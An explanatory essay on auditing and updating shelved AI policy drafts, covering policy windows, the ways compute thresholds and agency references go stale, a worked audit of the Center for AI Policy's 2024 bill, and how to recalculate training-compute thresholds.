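# Keeping Prepared AI Policy Drafts Up to Date

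## What a shelved policy draft is and why it goes out of date

A shelved draft is a policy text that its authors write in advance and hold until there is political support to adopt it. In AI policy the authors are mostly advocacy groups, think tanks, legislators' staff and officials. They write early because political support tends to come suddenly, often after an accident or an attack, and to fade soon. But AI changes while the draft is shelved. A draft from 2023 may contain a number that suited that year's models, or give a job to an agency that has since changed its mission. Keeping drafts up to date means finding and fixing such parts before anyone needs the text.

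Different kinds of drafts age differently. A bill needs the votes of a legislature and has to fit the statutes in force on the day it passes, which may have changed since it was drafted. An executive order needs only a president's signature, so a successor can revoke it just as quickly, and it can direct agencies to use only the powers they already have. An agency rule fills in the details of an existing statute, so if the statute changes, the rule may lose its legal basis. A treaty text needs several governments to agree on the wording and then ratify it. A crisis runbook is an internal document, not a law. It lists whom to call in the first days after an incident, which existing powers officials can use at once, and which shelved drafts to use, and it goes out of date as soon as the people in it change jobs.

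### Policy windows

The idea of holding a proposal until its moment comes owes most to the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 study of the American federal government, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* (DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, 2024) summarizes his model, in which three streams of activity run more or less independently. The problem stream holds the issues competing for policymakers' attention, the policy stream holds the ideas and solutions that people inside and outside government develop, and the political stream holds the circumstances, such as an election result or a change in the national mood, that make politicians willing to act. A policy window is a short period, often after a crisis, when the three can meet and a legislature or government can adopt a proposal it previously blocked. Kingdon called the people who bring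 the streams together policy entrepreneurs. They put time, energy and money into a change they want, and they connect their solution to whatever problem has just become urgent.

Attention jumps quickly from one issue to the next, while a workable proposal takes years and sometimes decades, because it has to pass through many hands and change until enough people can accept it. Kingdon called this process softening. He wrote that once the window opens, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch" (quoted in Cairney, 2018, *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*).

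Cairney's review of later research qualifies this account. A quantitative study of Canadian politics suggests that elections may be the most frequent windows, so a drafter can plan for some windows by the calendar. Policymakers also often choose a vague idea when a window opens. British governments, for example, enthusiastically adopted "prevention" in public services with little discussion of how to deliver it. In the rare crisis that overturns a whole way of thinking about policy, the old ideas and their advocates may lose all influence, and drafts based on those ideas may become useless. Kingdon's framework is also less precise than its popularity suggests. DeLeo and colleagues cite a review of more than 300 articles which found that scholars who use his terms do not all define them as he does. The framework explains well why preparation can help, but it is a poor tool for predicting when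 it will.

### Compute and the terms built on it

Many drafts on advanced AI use training compute to define whom they cover. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of the kind of number that computers use for fractions and very large quantities. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a model or its developer falls under a rule. The EU's AI Act, for example, uses 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) lists practical reasons why regulators like this measure: compute is easy to quantify, hard to hide and dependent on chips from a few manufacturers, and a model's prediction errors fall predictably as training compute rises.

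Several developments weaken the link between that count and what a model can do. One is rising algorithmic efficiency, which means that better training methods reach the same capability with less compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. If a capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, then after two years it takes about 1.1 × 10^25 at the slow rate and about 2.8 × 10^22 at the fast one. At either rate, a threshold meant to cover that capability has to be lowered.

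Inference compute is the computation a developer or user uses to run a trained model. More of it lets a model reason for longer, or produce many answers from which the best is chosen. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which had extra training in reasoning and used more inference compute. For a small amount of additional compute, the score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. These models are now old, but the mechanism still applies. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that a capability which needs 10^26 training FLOP in a model that answers in a single pass might need only 10^24 in one that uses repeated sampling and longer reasoning. The paper has better support for its finding that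 existing regimes all attach duties to training compute and none to inference compute.

Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a more capable one, so that the smaller model gains much of that capability at lower cost. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that developers can use distillation to obtain comparable models that stay entirely below a threshold. It also notes that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training run.

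### The case for writing in advance

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) give the fullest recent explanation of why it is worth drafting early even when the technology moves this fast, in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House. They think that binding international rules on AI are close to impossible under present politics, but that a crisis could change this for a while. Only rare, highly visible shocks that concentrate harm and hold attention produce new rules, and the opportunity ends when attention moves on, interests regroup or another crisis arrives.

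The paper's main historical claim is that crises speed up the use of existing mechanisms and rarely create new ones. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, central banks, finance ministries and the G20 already existed, and governments built the Financial Stability Board out of an earlier forum. But poorer countries had little say in the negotiations and had the new rules imposed on them. The paper offers only suggestive evidence that preparation helps, because its three case studies are all crises that drew a large response and cannot show how many prepared texts were never used.

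What should a prepared text look like? Chatham House calls such texts "off-the-shelf" strategies and sets three requirements for them.

- The core must be fixed. The parties settle scope and function in advance, along with the key obligations, the technical and political language, the means of implementation and, in general terms, how to manage compliance and enforcement.
- There must be room for tailoring. The text should allow adjustment after adoption, ideally through an amendment mechanism, and should consist of modules, so that governments can choose the sectors, actors and institutions that fit the crisis they actually have.
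- Enforcement should run through mechanisms that already exist, either instead of new ones or alongside them.

As an example of a draft that waited, the institute cites an American-led amendment on refrigerant gases that was ready years before governments adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. The institute also advises negotiators to postpone the hardest questions, including burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty, to a later stage of approval and entry into force. This makes agreement easier in quiet times, but a draft that postpones too much is hardly ready, because it leaves its most contested clauses for the weeks when there is least time to argue about them.

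### Two arguments for holding back

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), made a general argument against doing specific work early. He described people as nearsighted about time, meaning that they see dangers less clearly the further off they are. Someone who spends a decade on one approach to AI safety may learn at the end that a different part of the problem mattered more, that others would have done the work anyway, or that later tools would have made it easier. Ord thought it quite plausible, as a judgement without data, that specific research done now has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

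Ord made exceptions for early work that corrects the direction of a whole effort, builds lasting skills or influence, brings in more people and money, or belongs to a task with what he called serial depth, meaning stages that have to follow one another. Drafting seems to have a good deal of serial depth, because Kingdon's softening is a sequence of objections and revisions, and ten years of it can't be compressed into two weeks by working in parallel. But Ord was least sure of this factor, and the business examples he knew of ran to a couple of years at most.

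His estimate also assumed a horizon of 25 to 35 years, because the expert surveys he was using put an even chance of roughly human-level AI at 2040 or 2050. Most of the text in a draft that legislators might use in two years deserves a much smaller discount. The exception is a number tied to algorithmic efficiency, which is hard to predict even two years ahead.

In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Anton Leicht (2024) concluded that the policy window that opened when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 was too small for safety advocates' ambitions. California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most advanced models, failed and left behind an organised opposition. President Biden's executive order on AI was in danger. The EU passed its AI Act, but this used up a lot of goodwill. Leicht traced part of this to the attempt to regulate systems that did not yet exist, since such rules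 create paperwork immediately, while their benefits come later and may go unnoticed. Advocates also had to describe vivid dangers to justify strict rules, and those who had relied on the risk of AI helping people make pathogens lost credibility when evidence suggested that current models gave only limited help. Leicht would have used the window to build up institutions such as the AI safety institutes, whose recommendations would then carry weight in the next one.

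Leicht granted that his view is weaker if dangerous capabilities arrive suddenly, without smaller accidents as warnings. The institutions have also turned out to be less durable than he hoped. The newsletter author gabsherm reports in *The Pre-Positioning Problem* (2026) that the American institute has since been restructured, with a narrower mission. And most of the drawbacks he counted come from campaigning for a text, since a draft kept private antagonises nobody. Some outsiders still need to read the draft, though, because it can't make people more receptive to the proposal until they do.

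These arguments lead to partly different conclusions about how much detail a draft should contain. Ord's supports working on the parts that would be useful against almost any AI danger: who has authority, what information they can demand, what penalties they can impose, and how a company appeals. Leicht's supports much the same parts, because they build institutions. Chatham House also wants the scope fixed, but this is harder to reconcile with the rest, because scope is the part of a text that depends most on the state of the technology. The best solution is probably to fix what the scope is for (which danger, which kind of developer) and leave the measure that implements it open to change.

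A three-page Treasury proposal set the terms of negotiation over the American bank rescue of 2008, according to gabsherm, who wants AI proposals short enough to do the same and sound enough to survive scrutiny. But a text can be so general that everyone supports it and no official can carry it out, as in Cairney's example of prevention policy.

### Three tests of staleness

A draft is stale if it covers the wrong things, if it assumes facts that no longer hold, or if no one could now enact or enforce it as written. For example, a hypothetical bill from mid-2024 might open with a finding that an AI model's capability depends on the compute used to train it, then require developers to submit every model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to the US AI Safety Institute for evaluation before release.

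The coverage test compares the models and companies that a draft covers with the ones its authors wanted to cover. The invented bill misses a distilled model that took 10^24 FLOP to train, however capable the model is. The bill can also cover too much. As developers spend more on training, models that no longer worry anyone will exceed a threshold set for the largest systems of 2024, and the evaluators will spend their time on those models.

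The test of facts concerns a bill's premises, which the bill may state in its findings or leave unstated. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that current regulation rests on the premise that capability grows mainly by scaling up pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a very large body of data. If developers find their gains elsewhere, lowering the number in the invented bill would restore its coverage for a time but leave the mistaken premise in place. The drafters might need a different measure instead. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute, which it describes as an imperfect measure.

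A failed premise does more damage to a draft that relies on it heavily. *Beyond Training* still accepts compute thresholds as a first screen for models that need closer review, but denies that they can govern what happens after training. Strong evidence that compute is a poor guide to risk would therefore undermine a bill that treats every model below the threshold as safe, but not necessarily one that uses the threshold only to select models for evaluation.

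A draft can fail the test of enactment and enforcement because laws or institutions have changed, even if the technology has not. The invented bill gives its central task to an institute whose successor has a narrower mission, so a lawyer would have to establish whether the new body may carry out the evaluations at all. Other references from the same period are more out of date. President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, and gabsherm lists the National AI Advisory Committee and the Cyber Safety Review Board among the federal advisory bodies that have gone dormant or dissolved. A draft that borrows its definitions from the revoked order needs them written out in full, and one that sends incident reports to the review board needs another recipient.

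## Listing what in a draft can expire

Most clauses in a bill, such as those that protect whistleblowers or let a company appeal a decision, will probably read much the same in five years. The parts that expire tend to be small, often a single number or name within a longer sentence, and a drafter who only skims will miss some of them. An audit is a slow, clause-by-clause reading of the whole text to list these parts and the assumptions behind each one.

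### The audit, step by step

The auditor keeps a ledger with one row for each part that can expire. Each row quotes the clause with its current value and then records four things:

- the assumption, meaning what has to be true for the clause to do its job;
- the evidence that would show that the assumption has failed, described precisely enough for someone else to look for it;
- the tolerable error, or how far the facts can move before the clause needs new text;
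- the date on which someone last checked.

It makes sense to start with the definitions, since many later clauses depend on them.

The assumption is the hardest entry to fill in, because drafters often copy numbers from older texts without the reasons for them. For example, the computer scientist Stuart Russell suggested a ban on lethal autonomous weapons that weigh less than 400 grams. Jason Green-Lowe, who came across the proposal as executive director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy group, suspects that the figure goes back to the St. Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which dealt with exploding musket balls. If a drafter writes down that the limit should separate swarms that hunt people from weapons that destroy tanks, a later auditor can test the number against real drones.

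Some assumptions are about things that don't exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the most important requirements in a federal framework proposed by OpenAI, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, rely on methods that nobody has developed. Each such prerequisite needs its own row. If a draft requires audits in its first year, the assumption fails if legislators take up the draft before there is an accepted way to do an audit.

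The auditor sets the tolerable error by asking how wrong a value could be before the clause covered different developers or required something different of them. Suppose a compute threshold is 10^26 FLOP, and the nearest models on either side used a fifth of that and five times that. An error of a factor of two would not change which developers are covered. If three models are within 20% of the threshold, the tolerance is much smaller. The tolerance can be larger for a threshold that triggers a registration form than for one that triggers a licence. It is zero for the name of an agency or the number of a statute.

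The standard clauses at the end of a bill need reading too. In *RTFB*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through CAIP's 2024 bill section by section but at first skipped the severability clause, which governs what happens to the rest of a law when a court strikes down part of it. A critic then pointed out that this clause was unusual because it directed courts to amend an unconstitutional provision, as far as the Constitution allowed, if striking it would leave the Act ineffective. Mowshowitz ended up liking the clause, but it would have unpleasantly surprised a legislator who had sponsored the bill without reading it.

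A language model can help with the first pass. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet* describes reading a 269-page discussion draft in about a week with a model's help. But when Zvi used Google's Gemini on the CAIP bill, the model struggled to determine what counted as a new "feature" under a training permit. A person should check every row a model fills in.

### Which parts expire fastest

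Numbers in a draft go out of date gradually, so an auditor can anticipate the change and estimate its speed. Names and legal references become wrong on a particular day, perhaps after an election or a reorganisation, and several clauses can go out of date at once.

Compute thresholds and benchmark scores drift fastest, because developers work to get more capability from the same compute and higher scores on the same tests. Even at the slow end of the estimates given earlier, the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds in a year. Money figures drift more slowly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputer at $7 billion in March 2025 and projected $200 billion for June 2030, or growth of about 1.9 times a year. If training budgets rose at the same rate, a developer that spent $300 million when a drafter set a $1 billion threshold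 would cross it two years later. Power figures drift slowest of the three. Computing performance per watt rose 1.34 times a year in the same data, so if a clause defines a large data center by its electricity supply, a data center just under the limit could hold about 1.8 times as much computing power after two years.

Technical definitions go out of date when developers change how they build systems. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that powerful AI systems now combine several models with other software and hardware, so a definition that covers one model describes only part of the product. Some drafters try to make a definition last by putting a date in it. According to *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a version of the California bill also covered models expected to perform as well as a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in 2024. This definition still works if better training methods reduce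 the compute needed to reach that performance. But by the late 2020s, quite ordinary models may reach the 2024 level, and someone will have to work out what that level was.

Findings, the factual statements at the start of a bill, can become outdated even when they remain true. For example, in the text published by the U.S. Congress, one finding in Senator Mitt Romney's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* lists the bodies that had warned about AI and national security, including the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which closed in 2021. The finding is still accurate, but a legislator in late 2026 would want newer evidence, such as the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, which according to the Center for American Progress prompted an executive order that June.

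A deadline can become too slow even if it runs from the day of enactment. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that the time allowed for reporting a safety incident fell from 15 days in the Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft of June 2026, to 72 hours in the FRONTIER Act, which followed in July.

Budgets usually expire on a fixed date. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the June draft authorised $100 million a year for a federal AI center through fiscal year 2029. That fiscal year ends on September 30, 2029. If Congress passed the same words in late 2028, the clause would fund the center for less than one year instead of the several intended.

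### Broken references to orders and agencies

Two changes in 2025 made a large share of the references in American AI policy drafts out of date. The Biden order, Executive Order 14110, was revoked, and in June the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Any draft that cites the order or the institute needs updating.

How to repair a citation of the order depends on what the citation was for. If the draft borrowed a definition from the order, the drafter only needs to copy it into the text. If the draft relied on the order for an agency's power to act, the drafter has to find that power in a statute or create it. If the citation only gave background, the drafter can delete it.

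Replacing an old order with a newer one is a poor solution because the newer one can become outdated too. Trump signed Executive Order 14179 within his first week in office, as BGR Group's *Federal AI Landscape Report* (2025) notes, and his administration moved from oversight toward deregulation. A drafter who cited that order in 2025 would have had to review the citation in June 2026, when Executive Order 14409 appeared. The Federation of American Scientists describes the newer order as a significant shift in the federal approach.

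Updating the institute's name in a draft is only the first step. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and already develops methods for evaluating advanced models, so a clause about testing methods fits it well. However, it has no legal authority to regulate, and the Foundation for American Innovation would leave licensing and enforcement to other officials. NIST was not a regulator before the renaming either, so a 2024 draft that told the institute to block a model's release without giving it new powers was defective from the start. The audit would have found this defect even without the renaming.

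Drafters have also disagreed about where such work should go. Romney's bill proposed an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office under a new Under Secretary of Commerce. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal that would give the work to the Department of Energy. A shelved draft should therefore probably describe the duties in full and name the agency in only one place, so that a sponsor can change it without editing the rest.

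References to statutes go out of date less often, but the change is harder to notice. A 2024 U.S. congressional bill defines artificial intelligence by citing the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 and a defense act for fiscal year 2019. Congress can change the cited text while such a bill is pending. In June 2026, the House Science Committee (2026) had before it an amendment that would rework a statutory definition of artificial intelligence and add separate definitions of an AI model and an AI system. The auditor should compare the current wording of each statute with the wording the drafter read. The U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* is a good place to check the 2020 act because it also prints related executive orders.

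### An audit of CAIP's 2024 bill

The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* announced a complete bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, on April 9, 2024. The bill would have created a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, to sort AI systems into tiers of concern. Developers of low-concern systems would have had no duties, while developers of medium-concern systems would have had to register their training plans and test for new capabilities every month. High-concern systems would have needed separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the model's weights (its trained parameters) and deployment. The agency would have defined a further category, extremely high-concern systems, after the bill passed. The bill also covered civil and criminal liability, whistleblowers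 and emergencies.

The table shows an audit of eight provisions, with the original values as Zvi reports them. The tolerances are judgements that another auditor might set differently. All eight rows were last checked in late 2026.

| Provision and value in 2024 | Assumption | Evidence of failure | Tolerable error | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A system below 10^24 FLOP starts as low-concern | Small training runs do not produce major security risks | A smaller model shows a dangerous capability | Factor of 3 | Expired: recalculate |
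| Only the "final training run" counts | That run uses nearly all the compute | Developers spend heavily on later training | 10% of total compute | Expired: count later training |
| At 80% on a listed benchmark, training stops and the system becomes high-concern | A score of 80% marks a dangerous capability | Harmless models pass, or dangerous ones score lower | A few percentage points | Expired: choose new tests |
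| A new agency issues four kinds of permit | Congress will accept licensing by a new agency | Leading bills use other methods | None | Open |
| Panels of three decide applications within 60 days | The agency has enough staff, and models change slowly | A backlog, or new versions every few weeks | One month | Doubtful |
| The agency reviews high-concern thresholds yearly, by September 1 | A year of change does little harm | Efficiency gains exceed the threshold's tolerance within a year | Factor of 3 | Too slow |
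| The agency defines "extremely high-concern" within 12 months and sets deployment rules within 30 | No such system appears sooner | A developer announces one before the rules exist | Six months | Too slow |
| The President can declare an AI emergency for up to a year | Courts and existing emergency law allow it | A contrary ruling or statute | None | Holds, pending legal review |

The 10^24 figure has expired, but it is less clear whether to raise or lower it. Zvi thought it too low in 2024. California's SB 53, a law on frontier models that the governor signed in September 2025, uses 10^26, a hundred times as much. Rising efficiency is a reason to lower the figure. At the slow rate, a capability that took 10^24 FLOP when CAIP published its bill takes about one-sixteenth of that in late 2026. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the thresholds have different purposes.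 CAIP's determines who has to register and run monthly tests, which is a reason to set it low and accept covering some harmless models. SB 53's determines who counts as a frontier developer. An auditor who recorded only the number, without the duty attached to it, could easily update it to 10^26 and remove the early warning that CAIP wanted.

The phrase "final training run" is easier to fix. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the SB 53 threshold includes compute for the original run and for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) and other material changes. CAIP could copy that wording almost directly.

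The benchmark trigger failed first. In the Epoch AI comparison described earlier, OpenAI's o1-high already scored well above 80% on the hardest MATH problems. If a test like that had been on CAIP's list, a developer would have had to stop training because its model was good at competition mathematics. The monthly tests also depend on this trigger, since they are meant to detect when a system crosses it.

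CAIP meant the annual review to correct such drift. At the slow estimate, efficiency gains reach the full factor-of-three tolerance in a year, and at any faster rate they exceed it. Zvi also pointed out that the agency had to ask each year whether the thresholds were adequate but not whether they were still necessary, so the reviews would tend to tighten the rules and seldom relax them.

The 12 and 30 months run from passage, so no calendar date has gone by. But if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the rules for the most dangerous systems would arrive in July 2029. The White House issued its June 2026 order about two months after Anthropic announced what Mythos could do. The comparison is a little unfair because an agency rule needs notice and public comment, so an order can move faster. Still, 30 months is hard to defend for the category that worried CAIP most.

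Whether CAIP's permit scheme is stale depends on the branch of government. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish safety frameworks, register and undergo an annual independent audit, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, also visible in state bills, that developers should publish and follow such frameworks. But the Center for American Progress argues that the executive branch now runs a licensing regime in practice. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview at the government's request and released it broadly after officials approved it. A sponsor could now present the permits as a way to put an informal practice under legal rules, an argument that was not available in April 2024.

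The emergency powers have held up best, mainly because they don't depend on any particular technology. Critics misread them at the time, so the row should quote the exact terms. In *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, Green-Lowe replied to one critic that the powers would lapse after two months without presidential approval, not six.

The Center for AI Policy (2025) also replaced the bill itself after a year. The new version, the Responsible AI Act, was released on April 29, 2025. It exempts developers who spend less than $1 billion on training, requires a report from independent auditors before a deployment permit, and renames the agency the Frontier AI Administration. It keeps the permits, hardware security, liability and emergency powers, so the main changes are to who falls under the bill and who does the checking. The $1 billion threshold will need updating too, since it will exempt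 fewer developers each year as training budgets grow.

### Specific text or general principles?

Five of the eight rows in this audit need new text after two and a half years, which raises the question of whether to write such detailed drafts at all.

Green-Lowe tells AI policy researchers to write full legal text, with named agencies and numbers they can justify, because legislators are too busy to work out the details of somebody else's idea and will turn to something easier. For example, he thinks a proposal should say that the Department of Energy will hire three full-time agents to collect yearly reports on every H100 and A100, two models of Nvidia chip, rather than just suggest that owners of advanced chips could register their location.

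Drafting also exposes problems that a research paper can avoid. People kept asking CAIP which department would run its proposed office. To answer, the staff had to compare departments and talk to NIST, and they learned that NIST did not regulate and didn't want to. CAIP concluded that the Commerce Department would need a new regulatory office, which Romney also proposed in December 2024. This agreement suggests that drafting leads people to practical questions with a limited number of answers, though it doesn't prove that either was right.

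The chip example also shows how specific text goes out of date, because a clause that names the H100 and A100 misses every chip Nvidia has released since. One critic of CAIP's bill objected that its definitions were too precise for a statute. They would first catch models that nobody meant to cover and later, as efficiency improved, might catch none. The critic thought such details belong in agency rules. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* supports part of the objection, since passing legislation is generally harder and takes more resources than agency rulemaking, so a bad number in a statute tends to stay there. CAIP answered that its bill let the head of the agency update the technical thresholds. That is a fair reply for a law in force, but until the bill is enacted there is no agency, and only the bill's drafters can correct it.

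But the vague parts of CAIP's bill were no readier for use. The bill left the permit criteria almost entirely to the future agency and did not define an extremely high-concern system. Zvi asked for at least a provisional definition. Such text hardly goes stale, because it contains so little to check. An auditor with a ledger could find and replace the 10^24 figure in an afternoon, but officials in a crisis would have to settle the bill's most disputed question without any starting point.

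A better argument against Green-Lowe is the work that full drafts require. A reader of his proposal replied that most policy ideas should fail before anyone drafts them, because many turn out to be impractical or harmful. Green-Lowe agreed that there should be five or ten ideas for every full draft, and objected only to putting five or ten times as much effort into the ideas. Neither of them counted the upkeep, which requires someone to maintain each full draft's ledger for as long as the draft waits. An organisation that writes ten bills but can maintain only three has probably written too many.

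On balance, Green-Lowe's advice is right for a draft that has a maintainer. If no one maintains the draft, an old number is worse than a blank, because a legislature in a hurry may enact the number without noticing its age, whereas someone would have to ask what belongs in the blank. Authors who expect to move on could leave out the values that will go out of date soonest and write in each space what the value has to achieve.

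## Recalculating a training-compute threshold

Several American laws and bills set their compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Anyone who updates that number, or the 10^24 in CAIP's bill, has to decide whether to raise or lower it. The drafter first has to decide what the threshold is for, because two reasonable purposes give thresholds thousands of times apart. After that, the arithmetic takes a few minutes.

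### How 10^26 spread

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 contained the first compute threshold in force anywhere, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal. The order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. No model on the market at the time had used that much. OpenAI's GPT-4, the largest publicly known model, had used about 2.1 × 10^25 by Epoch AI's estimate, so the threshold was nearly five times GPT-4's training compute.

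President Trump revoked the order, but legislators kept using its threshold. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado lists the later legislation that drew on it. California's SB 53 uses it to define a frontier model and reserves the strictest duties for developers with at least $500 million in revenue. New York's RAISE Act had a similar threshold but at first also set a minimum of $100 million in compute costs and covered distilled models. Amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions and adopted California's wording. Illinois's SB 315 and the draft Great American AI Act use the same definition.

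Maldonado finds no strong technical basis for any of these definitions. That seems right as far as capability goes, since nobody in 2023 could test a model of that size. But the number had a rough logic, because it exempted every existing model and covered the next generation. That reasoning no longer held after February 2025, when xAI released Grok 3, the first model to pass 10^26. When California's governor signed SB 53 seven months later, the same threshold covered products already in use. A drafter who copies 10^26 from a 2026 bill should date it October 2023 in the ledger, because nobody has recalculated it since.

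GPT-4's training compute was already above the 10^25-operation threshold in the EU's AI Act when legislators adopted it in June 2024, so the Act applied to existing models from the start. The European and American thresholds also differ in legal effect. Above 10^25, the EU only presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and a developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. According to the law journal article, the Act also counts all computation meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data, whereas most estimates of training compute include only the final pretraining run. A developer could therefore report two different totals for one model, so a drafter who copies a threshold from one system to the other has to copy its counting rule too.

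### Two purposes, two thresholds

Governor Newsom requested *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. The report (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advises the state to say clearly what outcome it wants from a threshold before designing one. It also recommends a way to replace the metric itself, in case a new value is not enough.

Suppose the purpose is to cover every model that can do what worried the drafter when the text was written. The threshold then has to fall as training methods improve. If g is the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability shrinks each year, and t is the number of years since the threshold was last right, then

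new threshold = old threshold ÷ g^t.

For example, suppose Congress takes up a draft in early December 2026, and its author copied the 10^26 figure on the day Biden signed his order. The figure is then 3.1 years old. The result depends heavily on g, and published estimates of g differ widely.

| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | Divide 10^26 by about | New threshold (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 3 × 10^24 |
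| 6 | 260 | 4 × 10^23 |
| 16 | 5,400 | 2 × 10^22 |
| 60 | 325,000 | 3 × 10^20 |

Other numbers in the draft may have to change too. The Biden order also imposed reporting duties on cloud providers with computing clusters above 10^20 operations per second, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes. At full speed, such a cluster needs about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations, but only a little over an hour to perform 4 × 10^23. If a drafter lowered the training threshold to 4 × 10^23 and left the cluster threshold unchanged, many clusters that could complete a regulated training run in a day would go unreported.

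The other common purpose is to cover only the largest models, on the theory that nobody knows yet what they can do. This requires raising the threshold. The largest figure on Epoch AI's list is 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok 3, and the published estimate for its successor, Grok 4, was about 5 × 10^26 in September 2025. A drafter who wants to restore the ratio of October 2023, when the threshold was about five times the training compute of the largest known model, would write 2.5 × 10^27.

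If efficiency improves sixfold a year, this threshold is more than 6,000 times the one that holds capability constant. The constant-capability threshold is 10^26 FLOP divided by about 260, while this one is 10^26 multiplied by 25, and 260 times 25 is 6,500. Both calculations start from 10^26 because, in 2023, any model above it would have been the largest ever trained and very probably the most capable. Since then, developers have used more compute for the largest models, while better methods have reduced the compute needed to match the old capability. At the same sixfold rate, a developer who trained a model with 10^24 FLOP in December 2026 would be well above the constant-capability threshold, despite using one five-hundredth of the compute of Grok 4.

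Researchers already advise governments both to raise compute thresholds and to lower them. *The Closing Window* aims to prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models, so it calls for lowering the threshold whenever such models can be trained below it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 because it is fixed while frontier training compute keeps growing. These proposals would move the EU figure in opposite directions, but they may not conflict on any fact.

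The drafter also needs to define "frontier." A threshold set at five times the compute of the largest known training run covers no developers when it takes effect. That suits a reporting rule for future models but is useless to a legislature responding to a recent accident. To cover the leading developers immediately, the drafter could set the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run. On the published estimates, that is 5 × 10^25, half the current threshold of 10^26.

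Both approaches have drawbacks. Holding capability constant assumes that the original worry was right. If models at the 2023 line prove harmless, lowering the threshold just sends more paperwork to more companies. Lowering also has a practical limit, since *The Closing Window* warns that compute rules would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a dangerous model. A rising threshold releases models from the rules because bigger ones exist, even if the older ones are as dangerous as ever. Holding capability constant fits better for a draft about a specific danger, such as help with building pathogens. A rising threshold is easier to defend for duties meant mainly to show the government new capabilities early.

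### How many models each threshold covers

Before choosing a threshold, a drafter should check how many models it would cover, because an agency with thirty evaluators can't examine three hundred models. Epoch AI's list, which runs only to about mid-2025, contains 33 publicly known models at or above 10^25 FLOP. Another 22 might belong on it. Of the 25 models with a numerical estimate, only Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 are above 10^26, and the Claude Opus 4 figure of 1.5 × 10^26 is marked as speculative.

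Many of these figures are rough. Developers often don't disclose their training compute, so Epoch AI infers it from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. So an outsider often can't tell whether a model near a threshold is above or below it, and there is little point in writing a threshold with more than one significant digit.

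For later years there are only projections. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) combines trends in investment, chip prices, the length of training runs and the number of models released each year. Its median projection is about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The low scenario, in which spending on the largest cluster stalls at $30 billion, gives about 10 by the start of 2027 and 61 by 2030. The high scenario, with a trillion-dollar cluster in 2030, gives about 80 and 528. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028.

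The 2025 projection leaves out unannounced models. It also counts a model and its later versions as one if they come from the same training run, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are a single entry. A law that treats each version as a separate model would cover more models. The number of regulated companies should be well below the number of models, because one company may train several of the thirty and a revenue test like California's excludes smaller developers.

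The same data give a rough idea of how many models a threshold held at constant capability would cover. In May 2025 at least 324 models were probably above 10^23 FLOP, and Epoch AI considered only 156 of them notable enough for its main dataset. A threshold of 4 × 10^23 FLOP would exclude some of these but cover many that appeared afterwards. Such a threshold could work for a one-page registration but hardly for an annual independent audit of every covered model.

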